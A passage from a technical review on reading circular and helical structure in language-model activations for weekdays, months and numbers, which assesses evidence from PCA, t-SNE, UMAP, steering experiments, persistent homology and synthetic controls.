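Roy objects to both pictures, arguing that no continuous transformation turns two linked circles into two unlinked ones and that a trefoil "is not isomorphic to a single large circle". If this were true of the curves themselves, the t-SNE and UMAP pictures would be wrong.

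It is not true of the curves. The map

$$K(\theta)\ \mapsto\ (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

sends every point of the trefoil to its own point on a circle. It is continuous in both directions, because the strands never meet. For linked rings, one can likewise send each ring to its own circle in the plane. The gap between the rings means that this causes no jump anywhere.

Roy's claim is correct for transformations of the whole surrounding space. No deformation of three-dimensional space can turn the trefoil into a round circle, and this can be proved by colouring a drawing of the knot. The drawing has a small break in the lower strand at each crossing, which leaves three separate arcs. The three strands that meet at each crossing must have either all the same colour or all different colours. Under this rule, the trefoil can be coloured with three colours, but a plain ring is a single arc and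 can have only one. Three basic moves are enough to turn any drawing of a knot into any other drawing of the same knot, and none of them changes whether more than one colour is possible. The trefoil and the ring are therefore different knots.

For two rings, the corresponding test is the linking number. To calculate it, one draws the rings flat, assigns each crossing between them $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which strand is on top and the direction chosen along each ring, and halves the total. The result is $1$ or $-1$ for the linked rings above and $0$ for separate ones, and it stays the same as long as the rings move without touching.

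Both tests depend on which strand is on top at each crossing, and a scatter plot does not record that. Reversing one crossing of the trefoil unties it but leaves its flat outline unchanged. Two overlapping circles in a plot could be linked rings or one ring lying on another. Even a layout that showed the crossings would not establish a knot or a link, and it would have to place unrelated points together to show them.

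Roy's own method, LSDR, has the same limitation. It always keeps a network of links that connects the whole dataset, so it joins two rings by at least one link whether or not they pass through each other. The resulting picture may better show how far apart the rings are, but not whether they interlock.

In more than three dimensions, every closed curve can be deformed into a round circle, and any two separate rings can be pulled apart. A strand can move aside along the fourth coordinate, pass the other strand without touching it, and move back. Data with hundreds of coordinates therefore contain no knots or links that a layout could lose, but the distances between strands and the spacing of turns are still real features of the data.

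As a pair of curves, linked circles fit in the plane side by side, although *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* calls them "not embeddable into two dimensions" when reporting UMAP's small gain from extra output dimensions. The gain more likely comes from the PCA initialization, in which the two rings cross. To separate in the plane, they have to pass through each other, but in three dimensions one can move around the other.

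The plain ring and the two separate loops are correct pictures of the curves themselves, but they don't show how the curves sit in space, which no flat scatter plot could establish. A gap in the trefoil's ring, points out of order around it, or two rings fused into one would be real errors. For data with three coordinates, anyone who needs to know whether two rings are linked can compute the linking number from the original points.

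## What the claims about weekday, month and number shapes rest on

A plot in which Monday to Sunday form a ring can support four quite different claims:

- The days come in calendar order around the ring.
- The activations lie along a continuous closed curve, and not only at seven separate places.
- A position between two days means something, for example late Monday night.
- The model computes with the circle, so that it finds the day two days after Monday by moving two steps round.

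The evidence for the calendar order of weekdays is strong, but it is weak for anything between the days. At least one well-studied model also seems to answer calendar questions by ordinary addition.

### How researchers found the shapes

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns many directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the results. The weekday and month plots usually show the second and third principal components, because the first mostly tracks how strongly the concept is present. That strength also sets the radius of the ring, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a flat circle.

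Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, scaled all the weekday and month activations from Mistral 7B to the same length and plotted three principal components instead of two. The rings bend up and down along the third component, which the two-component plot could not show.

For numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a formula instead of looking for a shape in a plot. They modelled the activation for the number $a$ as

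$$h_a\approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and found the matrix $C$ by linear regression. They call the result a generalised helix: four circles that share one straight direction. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 359, although the peak at 2 disappeared when they included one more number. They chose 100 partly because we count in base ten.

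*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shapes from how often words occur together.

| Work | Distinct values | Projection or fit | Intervention on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | 7 weekdays, 12 months | two principal components, usually the second and third | yes, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
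| Modell and colleagues | 7 weekdays, 12 months, 100 years, 365 dates | three principal components | no |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 100 numbers | regression after PCA to 100 dimensions | yes, mainly on GPT-J |
| Karkada and colleagues | 12 months, among others | a formula for every principal component | no, but they removed word pairs from the text statistics |

At whole numbers $\sin(\pi a)$ is always zero, so the "circle" of period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. The circle of period 5 has five points, and the circle of period 10 has ten. Only the circle of period 100 has a separate point for each number.

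### The chance of getting the order right

The seven weekdays can go round a ring in $6!/2=360$ orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, so a random arrangement would show the calendar order about once in 360 tries. Engels and colleagues chose the views that showed a circle most clearly, and picking the best of four planes would raise the chance to about 1 in 90. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so choosing a good view cannot explain the month circle.

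Gupta and colleagues also found the weekday order without any projection. They computed the seven centroids in the full activation space of Llama 3.1 8B, and the shortest closed tour through them followed the calendar. The order held at every layer from 2 to 28, where a layer is one of the model's 32 successive processing steps.

A circle that appears only after training a probe is weaker evidence. For their interventions, Engels and colleagues used a linear probe that maps five principal components to positions on a circle. After centring, the seven day centroids vary in at most six independent directions. If all five components depend only on the day, the probe can reproduce on average five sixths of the variation in any arrangement of the seven days, including a scrambled one. For twelve months, the average is five elevenths. In this case the circle does not depend on the probe, because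 plain PCA on the same prompts shows it in the first two components at many layers.

### Why text produces a ring

Months form a ring even in word embedding models. These are much simpler than language models: they give each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which $i$ and $j$ occur together, the models in effect learn the leading eigenvectors of

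$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Karkada and colleagues found that, for two months, this number depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. April is to May roughly as October is to November. Each month's row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of such a table are waves around the year, for the same reason that Laplacian eigenmaps draw a ring. The month at angle $\theta$ gets the vector

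$$(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos2\theta,\ a_2\sin2\theta,\ \dots).$$

If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between two months, the amplitudes $a_n$ shrink as $n$ grows. The waves with one cycle per year are the largest, so the first two principal components show a circle, and the faster waves appear as ripples in the other components.

The ripples should be substantial. For twelve evenly spaced months, the circle accounts for at most 63% of the variance under the exponential rule, and the two-cycle waves have at least half the amplitude of the one-cycle waves. This would explain the bends that Modell and colleagues saw in the third component. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the roundest view of the shape, which is much less round overall.

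Karkada and colleagues then deleted every entry that paired two months from a table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months, excluding the ambiguous word "May", in a circle in the right order. The information survives in the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

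The same theory matches month activations in language models well. A word embedding model has a month circle even though it does no calendar arithmetic, so a language model could have one for the same statistical reason without using it to calculate.

### From separate points to a curve

Modell and colleagues propose that a continuous one-to-one map links a concept's values to directions in activation space. For a concept with seven separate values, such as the day of the week, this predicts only seven separate points, so a ring of weekdays cannot show that the model represents a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues say that the days and months in their main plots lie at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners.

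Concepts with more values are a better test. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and ranked the activations by their distance from 1900 along this graph. The rank correlation with the calendar was above 0.99. They also tested all 365 dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, where distance along the neighbour graph had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates. The dates fill in the ring between the months, which twelve month names alone cannot show. But the embedding model is separate from GPT-2 and was built to compare texts, and the analysis kept only the first few principal components.

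Kantamneni and Tegmark tested continuity for numbers by fitting a helix of period 100 without the numbers that end in 3. When they projected the omitted numbers onto it, each fell roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95. The fitted curve can therefore predict the position of a number left out of the fit. But all the omitted numbers are whole numbers the model has learned well, so the test does not show whether 92.5 has a place on the curve.

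Whole numbers also sample the circles with short periods very coarsely, with only ten points per turn at period 10, compared with 200 on the synthetic helix discussed earlier. Consecutive numbers need not be close together. If all four circles had radius 1 and there were no straight-line term, 37 and 38 would be 2.4 apart but 37 and 47 only 0.6 apart, because 37 and 47 share the same place on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. In GPT-J the circles with longer periods are larger, which narrows this difference and may reverse it.

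### What lies between two days

Positions between Monday and Tuesday on the ring would most naturally represent times of day. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version moved towards Sunday and the late version towards Tuesday, as expected if the ring represents a continuous week.

Gupta and colleagues measured the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B. Explicit clock times moved a day's activation at most 6.30 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44.33 to 59.81 degrees apart. If each day filled its own share of the ring, the earliest and latest hours would have to move its activation about 22 to 30 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times.

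They also steered the model, changing an activation while it ran, to test whether it uses these shifts. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large move off the ring, in the direction that separates "late" from "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the ring.

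Uncertainty about the day is another candidate. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how likely each day was. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21–27% closer to the centre of the ring than when one was certain. They stayed about as close as before to the line from the centre through one of the two days, rather than moving into the gap between those lines. These lines are the "spokes" of the paper's title.

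The last search used 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and ending in the name of a day. At first the ring looked well filled. Measured in ring radii, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clusters. The preceding text had shifted all seven days together and turned the ring only a little.

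This is good evidence against a filled ring, because it does not depend on how one draws the curve between the centroids. Its main weakness is that every activation came from the name of a day, and the name itself may place the activation near one of seven positions. The uncertainty test partly addresses this weakness, because its activations came from the full stop at the end of the sentence.

### Seven minima of sensitivity

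Gupta and colleagues also joined the seven centroids with a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes through each of them. They moved the activation for a day's name along this curve at layer 2 and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. With equal steps along the curve, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between.

Sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28, had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended inwards and outwards along the spokes. Earlier work had found low sensitivity around activations that occur in normal use, so this pattern suggests that the model does not normally produce the activations between the days.

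The size of the effect depends on how one measures it:

| Model | Sensitivity to moves along the ring, between days relative to at days | Sensitivity averaged over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 times | 1.12 times |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

In GPT-2 XL, the pattern appears almost only along the ring. In Llama, part of the effect comes from changes in the model's scores for the day names themselves, although a weaker sevenfold pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those names. They caution that researchers do not yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity or whether such regions reliably mark normal activations. The seven minima are therefore weaker evidence than the seven clusters in web text.

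### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, also steered Llama 3.1 8B along a spline through seven weekday centroids. As they steered from Monday to Thursday, probability moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they steered in a straight line between the same two centroids, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

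The two experiments used different prompts and steered the model in different places. Wurgaft and colleagues asked questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and steered at layer 28, at the last token before the answer. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and steered at layer 2, at the name of the day. Day names had 74% of the next-word probability in the question prompts, but only 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

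To find which difference mattered, Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the question prompts. Steering the day's name at layer 2 again gave steps, and steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth change, so the prompt does not explain the difference. The effects of layer and token are harder to separate, because steering the answer position never worked before layer 18 and steering the day's name never worked from layer 22 on.

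Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so mixing the Monday and Tuesday activations there mixes their probabilities fairly directly. This can happen even if the model never uses the states in between.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the steered outputs are natural because they stay close to a curve of the model's normal outputs. On their measure of distance from it, weekday steering scored 0.34 along the spline and 0.93 along straight lines. But that curve is itself a spline through seven averages. An output split evenly between Monday and Tuesday can count as natural because the curve passes near it, even if the model never produces that split without steering.

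The reported correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve adds little to the evidence for the order of the days, because any two evenly spaced rings with the days in the same order would have a correlation of 1. The straight-line distances are more informative. For months, their correlation with distances along the output curve was only 0.53, while a flat, evenly spaced ring of twelve points would give about 0.97, so the month curve at layer 28 is probably strongly bent or unevenly spaced.

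### Does the model calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the activation for "Monday", they replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they varied the point's distance from the centre, Mistral 7B's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

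These experiments show that later layers use the circle to identify the day named in the prompt, but not how the model adds two days to it. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, about as many as guessing would give.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B does month arithmetic. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes $6+8=14$ and then converts 14 to February. The sum appears at the last token in layer 18.

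The best evidence comes from swapping part of the activation between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, copying into addition problems worked more than 60% of the time and never produced the name of a month. Sums of 3 and 15 also stayed distinct, although both mean March and would share one place on a twelve-month circle.

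Consistent with this, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle, but the swaps do not depend on that search.

The model does seem to use circles for the addition itself, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons at layer 18 that write to these circles. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Directions learned from ordinary addition could also steer the answers to month, weekday and hour questions, but only when made ten times stronger.

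An intervention on GPT-J supports the number helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activation for a number with the one a fitted helix predicts, and measured how far the score for the correct sum recovered. The helix restored 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect. The helix did worse than the principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so it probably does not capture the whole representation of a number.

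The finding about months comes from one model and from questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, so the model could still use the month circle in that step.

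## What a t-SNE or UMAP plot can show about a circle in a language model

The studies in the previous section found weekday and month circles with PCA, regression or distances between centroids. Many researchers would try t-SNE or UMAP first, and the plot would depend on how the activations spread around the circle. Most of the figures below are calculated from ideal data. The text names the study wherever a result was measured on a language model.

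### Seven islands with no links between them

Suppose a researcher collects 100 activations for each day of the week. Each day's activations form a tight group, and the centres of the seven groups are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so neighbouring centres are 0.87 apart. The points scatter around their centres by 0.05 in each direction of the plane. Every point is then within about 0.3 of the 99 others from its own day and more than 0.5 from the points of all other days.

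With UMAP's default of k = 15, each point has 14 links, all within its own day, so the graph has seven separate pieces and no information about which days are adjacent. Seven groups in scrambled order, or all equally far apart, would give the same kind of graph.

The first link to another day appears at k = 101, when a point's neighbours already include the 99 other points from its own day. UMAP fixes the total weight of a point's links at $\log_2 k$, which is only 6.7 at k = 101 and 9.5 at k = 700, and the links to those 99 close neighbours can account for all of it. For a typical point, a link to another day gets a weight below a billionth, so a run of 500 rounds would practically never use it. With groups this tight, no value of k joins the days.

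t-SNE is different, because perplexity counts neighbours directly. Up to a perplexity of about 99, a point can find all its neighbours within its own day. Above that, some weight has to go elsewhere. At perplexity 120, about 4% of a point's weight goes to the two adjacent days and almost none to the days beyond, so the weights now contain the calendar order. Few people would choose such a high perplexity for 700 points unless they already suspected a ring.

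### What decides where the islands go

In t-SNE, every point repels every other point at any distance. With no links between the clusters, nothing pulls them back together, so they keep drifting apart, more and more slowly. The repulsion also doesn't depend on the order of the days. If the clusters have the same size and shape, swapping Monday's cluster with Thursday's leaves the loss unchanged, and all 360 orders of the days around a ring are equally good.

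Repulsion doesn't favour a ring. For small islands far apart, the repulsion term for each pair is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance between them. Six islands around a seventh have a total repulsion about 10% lower than seven islands in a ring with the same overall spread. The arrangement therefore depends largely on the starting layout.

In this clean example, the common default initializations of t-SNE and UMAP both already show the circle. Initializing t-SNE with PCA puts the seven groups in calendar order. For a two-dimensional embedding of a graph with more than four disconnected pieces, umap-learn computes the centroid of each piece in the original data and arranges the pieces by the distances between centroids. Seven evenly spaced groups therefore start in a ring, even though no edges in the graph connect one group to another.

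With four or fewer pieces, the same code ignores the distances and places the pieces at the ends of a cross, in the order they first appear in the data file. Four well-separated groups for the seasons, sorted from spring to winter, would therefore start in calendar order around the cross even if the activations contained no cycle. Shuffling the rows is an easy way to check for this.

### Seven centroids, and a ring without gaps

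Plotting only the seven centroids avoids the problem of separate pieces, but seven points are too few for the default settings. scikit-learn's t-SNE rejects a perplexity of 30 because it must be smaller than the number of points. umap-learn lowers k to 6 and gives a warning. Each centroid is then linked to five of the six others, so only the weights of the links distinguish near days from far ones. The weight is 1 for adjacent days and about 0.4 for days two apart. A plot adds little here, because the 21 distances between the centroids fit in a small table.

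If the 700 points are instead spread at random around the whole circle, the graph at k = 15 almost certainly forms a complete ring. Only about one such sample in 350 has a break. A random start should usually work too. By the earlier estimate for t-SNE at perplexity 30, early exaggeration shrinks the two-cycle wave to about a fifth the size of the one-cycle wave, which normally leaves a simple loop. This ring is much easier to close than the 7,000-point circle that t-SNE tangled.

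Tight groups and a continuous ring look very different in clean data, but noise can hide the difference. Suppose we add Gaussian noise in each of 50 dimensions to the seven exact positions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly 1% of the links at k = 15 join adjacent days, which is enough to record the order of the days. With a standard deviation of 0.25, only about half of a point's links stay within its own day, and most of the others go to the two adjacent days. The graph is then a thick ring, much like the graph of a noisy continuous circle, and UMAP could draw an unbroken loop even though the data has seven separate states.

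### What a visible ring supports

A ring of seven weekday clusters in calendar order, like any ring, is stronger evidence when it appears from random starts than from the default one. If the neighbour graph had no links between days, a ring from a random start would have the right order about once in 360 tries, and rings from two independent starts would both have it about once in 130,000. If the order recurs across random starts, the graph must contain it, so adjacent days are near neighbours in the activations.

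An unbroken ring also supports the order of the days, but it is weak evidence that the model represents anything between them. Noise can fill the gaps, as in the 50-dimensional example. A researcher can check this by colouring the points by day and by the supposedly continuous variable, such as the hour. If the points between Monday and Tuesday are a random mixture of hours, the unbroken ring does not reflect a continuous representation of time in the model.

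A clear ring in a t-SNE plot can also reflect only a tiny part of the variation in the data. Suppose 200 points lie on a circle of radius 1, and each is moved 14.1 units in its own direction, perpendicular to the circle's plane and to every other point's direction. This adds 400 to every squared distance, so all the distances now lie between 20.0 and 20.1. As with the exaggerated clusters, t-SNE's weights do not change. PCA would draw the circle too, but it would also show that the ring is faint, because the first two components would account for only 1.5% of the variance. A t-SNE plot comes with no such figure, and it would look just as convincing whether the ring accounted for half a percent of the average squared distance or all of it.

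*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* proves that any two pictures of the same number of points, if t-SNE's forces are in balance in both, can come from two datasets of such nearly equidistant points whose squared distances differ by as little as one likes. In a test with 200 points, changing the squared distances by at most 1% gave strikingly different t-SNE pictures, and UMAP was also very unstable on the same data.

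The changes in that test were chosen to produce particular pictures, and ordinary noise is very unlikely to put twelve months in the right order. So the result gives more reason to doubt an unlabelled loop found by browsing many plots than one whose labels follow an order fixed in advance.

### What a missing ring supports

A plot without a ring is poor evidence against a circle unless the same procedure would have shown a ring if the circle were there. If the points form tight groups, those groups can end up in any order on the plot. PCA initialization may show the circle edge-on. Noise may also have destroyed the neighbor graph, which is more likely in higher dimensions.

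Separate islands are also weak evidence about continuity. If every prompt ends in one of seven day names, the plot contains only seven kinds of activation, and a gap may only mean that nobody sampled the activations between them. Gupta and colleagues used varied prompts and interventions to conclude that weekdays are seven separate states, and a plot of day names could not replace that evidence.

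A model can also learn from cyclic data without forming a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. The features formed a circle when the middle layer was narrow, but formed opposite pairs when it had six to ten dimensions and the output was non-linear. A plot without a ring could therefore be correct, even for the months of the year.

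The absence of a ring in the plot is evidence against a circle when there are several hundred activations, spread evenly over a property that should be continuous, and a synthetic ring with the same noise nearly always appears as a closed loop.

### How language-model studies use these plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but unsuitable for comparing distances between clusters. Reading the order of seven islands in a plot requires comparing those distances, so by their judgement neither method is suitable for it.

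Some language-model researchers already use UMAP to show groups and PCA to show shapes. Prieto and colleagues used UMAP for clusters of related words and PCA for a circle of months. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, used UMAP to show that the outputs of two kinds of component in GPT-2 and LLaMa lie in separate regions. They used PCA for the helix formed by GPT-2's position vectors, because UMAP "does not meaningfully preserve geometric shapes in Euclidean space". They plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components, which lowers the risk of viewing a curve from only one angle.

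Ning and colleagues also ran UMAP repeatedly on LLaMa activations. The two regions stayed separate every time, but in three of six runs a few outliers compressed the rest of the plot. In one run, UMAP merged activations from two different texts, placing them almost on top of each other even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.08, which means they point in nearly perpendicular directions.

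Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case for UMAP in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They plotted 260,000 points, each with 16 numbers, one for each attention head of a small model. Each number measures how changes to that head's weights are related to the loss on one token, so the points are not activations. The first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance and the second for 2.6%. The UMAP plot shows a long, thin body with a "fin" of space tokens that follow other spaces. This fin does not stand out in the first three principal components.

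They varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear at every setting. They also found a fin in all four models they trained, and showed without a plot that the 16 numbers change with the number of preceding spaces. This is good evidence for the fin, but weaker evidence for how it develops. In the main model the fin separated from the body during training and later rejoined it, but in two of the four models it never separated.

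### When t-SNE and UMAP agree

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rely more heavily on the picture in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and used UMAP, with n_neighbors = 300, to plot the model's 2,560-dimensional final-layer activations as it wrote the fifth digit of each answer. Each digit from 0 to 9 had its own region in the plot, split by the carry from the column to the right (0, 1 or 2). They describe continuous threads running from one digit's region to the next as the carry increases.

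They favor UMAP over PCA because PCA showed only the digits and had much lower trustworthiness (0.8633, compared with 0.9907 for t-SNE and 0.9953 for UMAP). They also take the similarity of the t-SNE and UMAP pictures as "strong evidence" that the threads are a real feature of the activations.

The agreement between t-SNE and UMAP rules out some explanations, such as a peculiarity of UMAP's random sampling. But the two methods can make the same mistake, because both build a neighbour graph of the same activations and use similar forces. They tore the synthetic sphere in similar ways, with trustworthiness scores of 0.995 and 0.996. Wen and colleagues report no continuity score, which would be more sensitive to a tear. Their figures support the claim that activations with the same digit and carry are close together, but are much weaker evidence that a thread connects one region to another.

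There are 30 combinations of digit and carry. If the 10,000 sums were spread evenly over them, each combination would have about 333 points, and all 299 of a point's neighbours could come from its own combination. Overlap or uneven group sizes may still produce links between combinations, but a researcher should count those links before interpreting the arrangement of the regions.

Wen and colleagues also argue that the first two principal components are evidence of a non-linear shape because they explain only 18% of the variance. A linear arrangement could give a similar percentage. Ten groups equally far apart need nine dimensions, and each of the nine components would explain 11% of the variance between groups, so the first two would explain about 22%. Wen and colleagues' linear probes recovered the carry with 97% accuracy, so a linear projection chosen for the carry would probably show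 what PCA missed.

They report that 0 and 9 lie far apart, whereas the two would be neighbors on a clock face of digits. Their choice of data is another possible explanation for this gap, because they stopped each sum at the first wrong digit. A false carry that turns a 9 into a 0 also changes the digit to its left, which the model has already written, so such a sum would usually have stopped before reaching the 0.

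The better evidence for the threads doesn't depend on the plot. Wen and colleagues moved activations along the line between two centroids and changed the digit the model wrote. Activations near the boundary needed a smaller push than those well inside a region. Distances measured in all 2,560 dimensions also changed with the continuous quantity that determines the carry. The carry itself rises with this quantity, so three separate clusters would show part of that pattern too, and the important part is a gradual change within each cluster.

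### A matched control

A researcher can find out what a plot of a known structure would look like by running the same procedure on synthetic data. For the weekday example, this takes three datasets of 700 points: a continuous ring, seven groups on the same ring, and seven groups that are all equally far apart. The researcher can make the noise realistic by subtracting each day's centroid from its activations, shuffling the residuals, and adding them to the synthetic points. The number of dimensions, any preliminary PCA, the starting layout and the settings should match those used for the real activations.

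If the noise is small, the calculations above predict the following pictures at ordinary settings:

| Synthetic data | Default start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ring | a closed ring | usually a closed ring |
| Seven groups on a ring | islands in calendar order | islands in any order |
| Seven equidistant groups | islands in any order | islands in any order |

Each dataset needs perhaps 20 runs, each with a new sample and random seed. The failure rate shows how much evidence a single plot provides. If the synthetic ring closes in 19 of 20 runs and the activations never form a ring, that is good evidence against a continuous ring with this amount of noise. If the synthetic ring closes in only 5 of 20, one plot of the activations without a ring is almost no evidence against a continuous ring. If noise makes the first two datasets look alike, the plot cannot distinguish a continuous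 ring from seven states.

The researcher should choose the settings before looking at the real data. Otherwise they could easily adjust k until the activations form a ring and then run the control only at that value.

### Testing the activations directly

Supervised multidimensional scaling replaces the search for a shape with a comparison between named shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from labels such as dates, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For a circle, the ideal distance between two labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ is

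$$d_{ij}=2\sin\!\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=|y_i-y_j|.$$

They place the labels at these ideal distances and use regression to find the linear map $W$ that best carries the activations $x_i$ to those places. The score is the error on activations left out of the fit, called the stress:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so higher is better. For dates in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.86, a semicircle 2.74, a straight line 2.40 and unordered clusters 0.51. With shuffled dates, the circle's score fell to 0.86. The dates are clearly in order, but the circle's lead over the semicircle is small. The ranking was statistically significant across 500 resamples of the data, but the resamples all come from the same activations, so they show only that this small lead is stable.

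The best of several shapes can also be a bad fit. In the same model, a circle was the best shape for the time of day at the end of the prompt, but it scored only 0.07 more than with shuffled labels. The shuffled labels gave 0.98, close to the score of about 0.97 that two unrelated arrangements of points around a circle would get.

With few labels, the method can fit almost any shape. When there were only two classes, warm and cold months, six of the seven shapes tested got identical scores. Days of the week would pose a similar problem. If their seven centroids vary in six independent directions, a linear map can send them to a circle in calendar order, a circle in scrambled order or a line. Leaving out some Monday activations does not help, because the remaining ones still determine where the map puts Monday. A fairer test is to leave out every Monday activation, fit the map to the other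 six days, and check whether Monday lands between Sunday and Tuesday.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the directions they found. Adding noise to these directions lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy, even with only two directions, while the same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model's answers depend on the directions, but noise would also lower accuracy if the model used them to separate clusters and never used the ring.

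Persistent homology needs no labels, and for clean data it can distinguish a continuous ring from seven groups. Both have one lasting loop, but the gaps between the groups make their loop appear at a larger distance. For seven tight groups on a circle of radius 1, the loop appears at a distance of nearly 0.87 and disappears at about 1.95. For 700 random points around the same circle, it appears at about 0.06 and disappears at 1.73.

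High-dimensional noise spoils this comparison for single activations. With noise of 0.05 in each of 4,096 directions, a typical pair of points is at least 4.5 apart, and the loop would die at only about 1.07 times its birth scale. Averaging 100 activations per day removes most of the noise and makes the loop detectable again, but it also removes any points that lie between the days.

Finer labels would help. A researcher could average activations for each hour of the week, which gives 168 centroids, and compute the loop in the plane of the ring. If the hours filled the ring evenly, the loop would be born at about 0.04 ring radii. If the hours produced only the small shifts that Gupta and colleagues measured for clock times, there would be a gap of at least 47 degrees between the most widely spaced neighbouring days, and the loop could not be born before about 0.8 ring radii.
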